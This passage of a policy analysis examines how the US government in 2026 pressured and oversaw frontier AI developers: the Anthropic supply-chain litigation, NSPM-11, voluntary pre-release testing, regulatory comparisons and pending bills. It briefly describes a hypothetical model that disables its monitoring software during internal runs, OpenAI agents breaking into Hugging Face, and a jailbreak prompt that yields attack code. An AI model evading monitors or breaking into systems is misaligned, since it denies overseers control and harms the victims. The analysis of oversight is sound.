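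In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, says a company can decline the military's business but cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on its product.

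On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

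The next afternoon, in a social media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company that supplied the army could not use Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

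### Two laws and two rulings

The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
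| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Status of the designation | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence behind the designation. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted in her order that the department tests each version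 before using it. She also noted that, the day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the government had acted without first giving the company a fair chance to respond, and that the facts did not meet the requirements of section 3252. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, but the department may still choose another supplier.

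The Washington court read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the department will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one through training. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

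Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deceptive interference because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, the word would not cover a restriction that a supplier states openly in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

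The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their views on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin had strong evidence of retaliation, because Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in the same posts that announced the punishment. But the Washington court was reviewing a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain, and the company's refusal to sign could by itself explain that exclusion.

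The majority's reading of "manipulate" is more troubling for other developers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them could qualify as risks under this reading. The Secretary would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, but in this case the court accepted a "clean break" without a detailed study of alternatives.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

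*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, for now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Contractors can still use Claude for their other business. By April, government lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's wider ban in court, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

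### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a memorandum that turned the department's position into general policy. Like an executive order, a national security presidential memorandum is an instruction to agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. Three of its provisions affect developers:

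- Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.
- Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, and must report each one to two White House advisers.
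- Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from several suppliers.

The memorandum does not name Anthropic or require companies to accept all lawful uses. It is unclear whether a contractual restriction counts as a capability to "prevent use" of a system. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, but it could sue over a breach of its terms or decline to supply the next version. An agency could therefore read the clause as covering only technical controls if it wanted to keep a supplier, or more broadly if it wanted to drop one.

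Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the policies to become contract requirements. If they do, developers will see the conditions before they bid, which is fairer than an ultimatum mid-contract. The termination clause is less predictable, because the memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern.

### The government as a customer

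The government's direct spending gives it limited leverage. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years is small compared with the billions that Anthropic said it stood to lose in 2026 if the full ban took effect. Most of the threatened loss was business with other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to weapons.

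Hegseth's attempt to restrict contractors' private business was his most powerful threat, but also one of the easiest for Lin to reject, because section 3252 lets the department exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems but does not let it forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere. A threat can still work before a court rules on it, and customers were already looking for alternatives in the month before Lin's first injunction on 26 March.

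The government's need for the best models weakens its position. In April, while one designation was still in force, the White House held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. According to news reports that month, the NSA and NASA were already deploying the model. Lin treated this as evidence against the government, since officials do not usually seek help from a company they believe might sabotage them. The memorandum's exceptions would let an agency keep using a supplier it had reason to drop, but the supplier would also learn from each exception how much the agency needs it.

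The government's leverage therefore depends partly on competition. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The government has strong leverage when several developers offer similar models, but little when one developer is months ahead in a skill the NSA wants. Buying from several suppliers would strengthen the government's position even if it never ended a contract.

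Agencies could use the same purchasing power to improve safety, for instance by buying only from developers that submit every major model for testing. But a contract usually covers only what the agency buys. Anthropic sold the government special versions of Claude with different safeguards, so a condition on those versions would not automatically protect the public. A developer with no federal customers could also ignore the condition.

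### Whether the voluntary framework is a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, whatever it calls the arrangement. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A government runs a licensing system if it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.
2. The Trump administration has begun to decide all three. It wrote a secret framework, asked OpenAI to limit its first release, and later cleared the model for everyone.
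3. A developer that resists can expect punishment, because the government cut off Anthropic's models in June and was already fighting the company over the supply-chain designation.
4. Other developers have noticed and now comply, so their participation is not really voluntary.

Conner objects that the steps together give the president control over releases without a statute, public rules or a clear route to court. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

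The first step stretches the ordinary meaning of a licence, which is a permission that a company legally needs. OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The difference matters because a company that defies a request can at least make officials find a legal basis for stopping it, though this freedom is of little use to a company that is afraid to defy the request.

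The evidence for the second step is good on timing and early access, at least for GPT-5.6, but weaker on standards. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply a fixed standard or decide case by case.

The third step is the weakest. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release, and the export directive followed a dispute over a flaw found afterwards. The supply-chain designation followed a refusal to change contract terms. Neither case shows what happens to a developer that declines a review before release, but both show that this administration will use strong measures against a company that refuses a request. A cautious executive might not care much whether the request was for a review or for something else.

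The administration's best answer to Conner is the no-licence clause in Order 14409, but he is describing what officials do with other powers. Better evidence against him would be a leading developer that refused a review, released its model and faced no consequences. No such case is public. Meta has no testing agreement with CAISI and is not known to have been penalised for that, but it attended the August briefing, so it is not a clear example of open refusal.

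Conner's description therefore fits a few companies better than it fits the industry as a whole. A developer whose leading closed model has strong hacking skills now has good reason to wait for officials' approval, as OpenAI did. The framework reportedly excludes ordinary open-weight models, so companies publishing them don't have the same reason to wait. The evidence doesn't support calling this a full licensing system, but "voluntary" is also a poor description of OpenAI's position in June.

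### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask, argue and criticise. The main limit is the First Amendment, which bars them from threatening a company in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their dealings with gun groups. According to the association, she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

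To decide whether a government request is coercive, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. The request to OpenAI might look coercive on some of these points, because the Commerce Department had just used its power against a competitor and everyone in the industry knew it. But no threat to OpenAI is publicly known, and Altman's post mentions only a request.

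OpenAI would also have had to show that officials were trying to suppress speech. Delaying a model because it might help hackers doesn't obviously target anyone's views, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. *Vullo* would have been much more useful to OpenAI if officials had demanded that GPT-5.6 give more favorable answers about the president.

Anthropic's case was closer to *Vullo*. Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Lin rejected this argument, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to exempt pressure on business relationships from the First Amendment.

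Lin's ruling also depends on whether the government was acting as a buyer or a regulator. Courts give it more latitude as a buyer, balancing its practical needs against a contractor's right to speak, much as they do for public employees. Lin held that officials were regulating when they tried to control contractors' unrelated business and make a public example of Anthropic. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test for buyers. A department that quietly let a contract expire would be in a far stronger position, even if it had the same motive, because the company would struggle to prove that motive.

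### Why companies seldom sue

A company that receives only a request may have nothing to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review final decisions with legal consequences, and a telephone call asking for a short delay is not such a decision. If the company complies, officials never have to issue an order that a judge could review.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Washington court took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's case, even though it expedited it. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. OpenAI's delay lasted only 13 days. Anthropic made a similar calculation in June when it negotiated its way out of the export directive while still suing over the designation.

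A company that wins its lawsuit may still receive little compensation. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Suing also exposes a company's own records. The San Francisco case put months of e-mails between Amodei and Michael on the court record, and the government cited a leaked memorandum in which Amodei had criticised the department to his staff.

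Much of the industry's support for Anthropic came from groups and individuals rather than rival developers. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities. Four technology associations argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the government may not use pretextual security findings to win disputes over commercial terms. Their members feared similar treatment, but an association can object without exposing any one member to retaliation. Anthropic sued only after receiving a public, written penalty that threatened billions of dollars in revenue. Few companies that only get a call from an official will have as much to gain from suing.

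## Why knowing about a model may not let the government act

The government can put heavy pressure on a developer without first proving anything in court, but it has a harder time making the developer fix a specific problem found in testing. Order 14409 sets up the testing but no procedure for acting on the results, so officials who find a problem have to look elsewhere for the legal authority to address it.

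### From a test result to an effective decision

Six conditions must be met before a worrying result changes what a developer does. The result must be credible, cross an agreed threshold and reach an official with legal power to act. That official needs a remedy that fits the problem. The decision must then survive any challenge, and someone must enforce it. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being met, and the chances were independent, all six would be met only about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). In practice the chances are linked, because an alarming result makes everyone try harder, but failure at any one step can still stop the process.

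An assessment's credibility depends on whether others can check the test. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can withhold them. A developer that hasn't seen the test cannot point out, for example, that a badly configured network made the test easier for its model. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors, who could catch such errors.

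An agreed threshold would establish in advance which results justify delaying a release. The order's threshold only determines which models officials can examine, so a model could score far above it and still be released on schedule.

The person who designates the models also has no power over sales. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this person heads an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The NSA cannot require a company to change a commercial product. The Commerce Secretary can impose export controls, but the order gives him only a consulting role and does not require the NSA to send him bad test results. Biden's order was better in this respect because companies sent their test results directly to the Commerce Department, which runs export controls.

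Even the right official may lack a suitable remedy. Export controls can block foreigners' access, section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information, and purchasing rules affect the government's own suppliers. None of them lets an official order a developer to repair a safeguard. Section 4 of Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecuting them does not change the model.

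If a developer sued, the government might have to defend its decision with classified test results. A judge could read them in private, but the company would struggle to rebut evidence it had not seen. The government largely avoids this problem when it uses export controls, because courts have so little power to review the evidence behind them.

Someone also has to check that the developer did what officials required. Once the order's access period ends, officials depend on CAISI's agreements or the company's goodwill to test a repair.

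### Three invented findings

In a hypothetical test, officials give 40 novices a hacking task and a new model, and give 40 others the same task and an older model. Twelve succeed with the new model (30 per cent) and nine with the old one (22.5 per cent). This doesn't show that the new model helps attackers more, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +27 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small, the testers would need more than 500 novices in each group, which is hardly possible in 30 days.

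This finding therefore fails at the first step. Even if it were solid, it would probably not justify a delay, since the older model already offers most of the same help. Officials could still use the trusted-partner stage to give defenders a head start without compelling anyone, so the voluntary framework roughly suits this case.

A serious weakness in safeguards is much easier to prove. Suppose testers find that a particular prompt gets a model to write working attack code in 45 of 50 attempts. The developer can repeat the test in an afternoon. But the order designates models by what they can do and sets no standard for their safeguards. If the developer insists on launching, the NSA has to persuade the Commerce Secretary to send an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and even then Americans could still exploit the flaw.

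The developer would more likely agree to a repair, and officials would then have to judge whether it worked. If a new filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Officials would therefore also need to know whether the developer notices and closes an account that fails 50 times in a row, which they can't learn from a review that ends before launch.

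The hardest case is a model that only the developer's staff use. In 3 of 20,000 research runs, it switches off the software that monitors it, and a worried employee tells an official. If the company let officials make 1,000 runs of their own, they would have only about a 14 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, so they need the company's records. They could demand the records under section 705 while it remains in force. The executive order would not help, because the company has no release planned.

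If the records confirm the employee's account, officials would still have to ask the company to stop, because no agency has a clear power to make a company stop using its own model on its own computers. An export letter could bar foreign employees from accessing the model, which might halt the research at a company that employs many of them, but American staff could carry on. The main computer crime statute that Section 4 cites mostly punishes people who intentionally enter systems without authorisation. In this example, the model has not left the company's systems, and the company could argue that nobody intended what the model did.

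### Limits that a new law would not remove

Congress could give officials the legal powers they lack, but they would still need the developer's help to use them well. In June, Anthropic had the weights, the records of customers' requests and the engineers who had built the earlier safeguards, so it was the only organisation that could quickly train a better classifier. An order to "fix the flaw" would leave the company to decide what counts as fixed, unless officials had a good test of their own. Officials need much less help to order a withdrawal, which makes that option tempting even when a repair would be better.

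Rivalry with China gives the government a reason not to restrict models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that Trump rejected the May draft of his order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This is a better argument against bans than against reviews. A developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the finished one, so a 30-day review delays sales more than research. But a foreign customer who suddenly loses access to a model has good reason to look for a supplier that Washington cannot block.

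Delay would be costly even without China. Suppose that holding back a model for a month costs $600 million, including the damage from attacks that defenders could have prevented with it, and that officials fear an attack that would cost $10 billion. Holding the model back is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 6 percentage points. Officials rarely know any of these numbers. Their incentives also favor delay, because everyone will hear about an attack that used a model they had cleared, while the victims of a delay are usually hard to identify. Cybersecurity executives complained loudly in June, but they were an exception because they were already using the models they lost.

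Penalties can also reduce what officials learn. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted the model. Another developer might conclude that sharing offers little protection, or that it should share more to stay on good terms with officials. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the restriction affects the industry's compliance. Outsiders can't yet measure the effect. In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

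Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect a company that promptly reported a near miss, while allowing penalties for hiding one. But removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company had filed a report.

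### Drugs, banks and cars

Three American regulators can both demand information and act on it.

| Regulator | What it sees | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Laboratory, trial and manufacturing data before sale, and reports of side effects afterwards | A halt to human trials; refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| Federal bank supervisors | A bank's books, systems and staff, throughout the year | An end to unsafe practices, more capital, the removal of managers |
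| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Reports of defects, injuries and complaints, mostly after sale | A recall and free repair |

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends its data to the FDA and may usually start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. To sell the drug, the company must then show through well-controlled trials that it works and is safe enough for its purpose. Order 14409 also allows a 30-day access period, but it does not let the government order a hold.

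The comparison holds less well for the decision to approve. A drug has a stated use and a fixed chemical formula, whereas a frontier model has too many uses to list and its developer keeps changing it. A standard review of a drug application takes about ten months, by which time a frontier model may have several successors. The FDA's powers after approval are also limited. It cannot order a recall of most ordinary drugs, though companies usually carry one out when the FDA asks.

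Bank supervision is a better guide to overseeing internal deployment. Examiners work inside the largest banks all year, so they can look at a risky practice before it hurts any customers. A bank can show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one reason to withhold them. AI companies could accept a similar arrangement for model weights and records of agents' behaviour.

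Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with its loans and draw on the records of thousands of failures, but no similar ratio shows whether an AI agent is safe. Banks also depend on federal deposit insurance, so they can hardly refuse supervision. Even with this information and power, supervisors sometimes fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

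Carmakers, like AI developers, do not need government approval to sell a new product. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. If they decide that a vehicle has a safety defect, they must tell NHTSA within five working days. If a company denies that there is a defect, the agency can investigate, order a recall and defend the order in court.

A similar system could work for proprietary models, because a developer can repair every customer's copy at once. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their driver-assistance software and sent most of them the fix over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, a step the 2026 framework does not provide for. But vehicle recalls often follow crashes, and waiting for that evidence is more tolerable when each crash involves a few cars than when one model could attack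 hundreds of companies in a night. A recall order would also come too late for an open-weight model.

### The European Commission's powers

The closest comparison is with the European Commission, because it oversees many of the same models and companies. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers had to follow those rules from August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The following powers are now in force:

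- **Information.** The Commission can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
- **Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, or by other means, including source code. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).
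- **Corrective measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a developer obey the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fines.** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates.

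A developer that ignores the Commission's "request" for a measure risks a fine. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, but every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The Commerce Department had no comparable procedure for the promises it obtained from Anthropic in June.

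European law also gives companies a reason to cooperate early. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign its code of practice and send more questions to those that do not. In May, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Under the American framework, by contrast, a developer that does not take part can expect fewer questions than one that does.

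So far the Commission has mostly used its power to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose "systemic risk" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said in response to the incidents with OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk describes urged European leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

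The Commission still has trouble finding out what happens inside American companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. That happened in July, before the new powers took effect. But a criticism in the open letter is that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report that Christoph cites recommends having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

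The European example shows that a law can give a government both information about frontier models and power over them without requiring approval for every release. It is a weaker guide to internal deployment, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. The Commission would struggle to regulate a prototype used only by a Californian company's staff. A developer could also leave the European market and keep selling at home. The developers' offices and engineers are within US jurisdiction, so a similar American law would be harder to escape.

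### When the government can act on little information

The events of 2026 also support the opposite claim, that the government had more leverage over developers than visibility into their models. Rozenshtein called the letter behind the June directive "standardless". Officials got at least temporary results from that letter, the supply-chain designation and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, although they published little evidence and had no agreed threshold or prior court ruling.

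These cases are strong evidence that the government can act forcefully, but weaker evidence that it knew little. CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them very strong. The people who restricted the model may therefore have ignored what their colleagues knew or given more weight to Amazon's warning, and giving testers more access would not have solved that problem.

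The July break-in supports the original claim that the government can find out more than it can act on. OpenAI's and METR's reports gave officials far more technical evidence about those agents than officials published about Fable 5, but the White House responded only with the voluntary accord of September. Part of the reason may be political, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic. The legal tools also differed, because export controls suit a product with foreign customers better than accidents during a company's own tests.

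The government is most likely to have more leverage over a developer than knowledge of its model when a proprietary model is on sale or about to be, and the developer cannot separate foreign users from Americans. This is also more likely if officials would be satisfied with a complete stop and the company would lose more by fighting in court than by giving in. Anthropic was in this position in June.

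The government is likely to know about more problems than it can act on when they arise in training or internal use, when officials want a specific repair that the developer refuses to make, or when people have already downloaded an open-weight model. The gap is wider if the developer is willing to sue and does not need federal contracts or goodwill.

Much of the government's power over proprietary models depends on an interpretation of export law that no court has tested. If a judge ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, officials would lose their fastest way to stop the public from using a model, and they would know about many more dangerous models than they could stop. They could still restrict foreigners' access to the weights.

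## The dispute over mandatory review before release

Congress could replace the government's untested use of export law with a statute written for frontier models. Most people who want such a statute agree that officials should know more about the models. They disagree about whether officials should run the tests themselves, whether a bad result should stop a release, and whether states may add their own rules. The White House and the Speaker of the House oppose any mandatory review.

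### Mandatory testing, with or without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Order 14409. The plan would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes, but it could not block the release. The developer would make the final decision and publish both the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or chips, the developer could release the model without penalty.

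The plan relies mainly on publicity to make developers act. A company that launched a model after CAISI had warned of a serious flaw would have to explain that decision to customers, insurers and perhaps a jury. That would worry a company with a reputation to protect, but it might not stop one that expected a competitor to launch first. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers, so the public might get only a vague account of the most important findings.

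Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The framework would give officials a veto. It proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department's letter took the company's newest models offline. That episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic's proposal would work, because the department never published a test that the models had failed.

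A wider coalition wants the government to write the standards as well. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national regulation and says that some safety requirements should take priority over faster progress.

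### The case for staying voluntary

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The June directive lends some support to his claim about the government's power. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the White House offered only a voluntary accord.

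A better argument for voluntary cooperation is that officials can change a voluntary framework in a week, while Congress might take years to amend a law that set the wrong threshold. Developers may also share more with testers they regard as partners than with regulators who can fine them. CAISI has done all its testing so far without the power to require it.

The administration's advice to Congress follows the same approach. The National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations the White House released in March 2026, recommends that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. But it also recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. Order 14409, issued three months later, was meant to achieve this.

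Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomes the administration's informal testing but wants a law "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". His concern is reasonable, since Trump ended Biden's reporting programme within hours of taking office and a future president could do the same to Trump's. A voluntary scheme also works only if the companies that most need scrutiny agree to it.

### Disclosure and independent auditors

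A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make developers disclose more and have outsiders check their work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June. It would require critical safety incidents to be reported, protect whistleblowers and give independent verification organisations a role, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support the bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

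In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the draft. The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). They include model cards (published descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

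Auditors can visit a company at any time of year, so they could examine training and internal deployment without delaying a launch. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. OpenAI's proposal addresses this by having CAISI certify the assessors. A harder problem is that, if the developer writes the plan that the auditor checks, the auditor might confirm that the company followed the plan without assessing whether the plan was adequate.

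### The proposals in Congress

The proposals differ most in what they would let the government do about a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Developers covered | What they must do | Federal power over a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Those using more than 10^26 operations to train a model | Submit to Energy Department testing, including for loss of control | No release without taking part | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted |
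| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers | Disclose risks and report incidents; independent bodies verify | None to approve releases | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Assess risks, hire auditors, report incidents | None to approve releases | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Developers of powerful frontier models | Build in a "kill switch" | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Not enacted |
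| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Meet a duty of care | Government could block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| National Policy Framework | No new testing duty | Follow existing law and industry standards | No new power | Recommendations only |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the toughest penalty, at least $1 million for each day of violation, but it sets no standard that a model must meet to be released. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release its model after alarming test results, though refusing the test would bar the release of even a harmless model. The Energy Department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, so the bill is partly a way to find out what a proper licensing law should contain.

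The Senate draft would have gone further. Negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters story cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that month, probably the same one. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

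The House has not moved much faster. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act is pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee and has seen no action since the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass a bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill expires and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That should help Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who published principles in October that give the federal government a testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Some Republicans are interested too. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a new group of members from both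 parties. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### Delay and China

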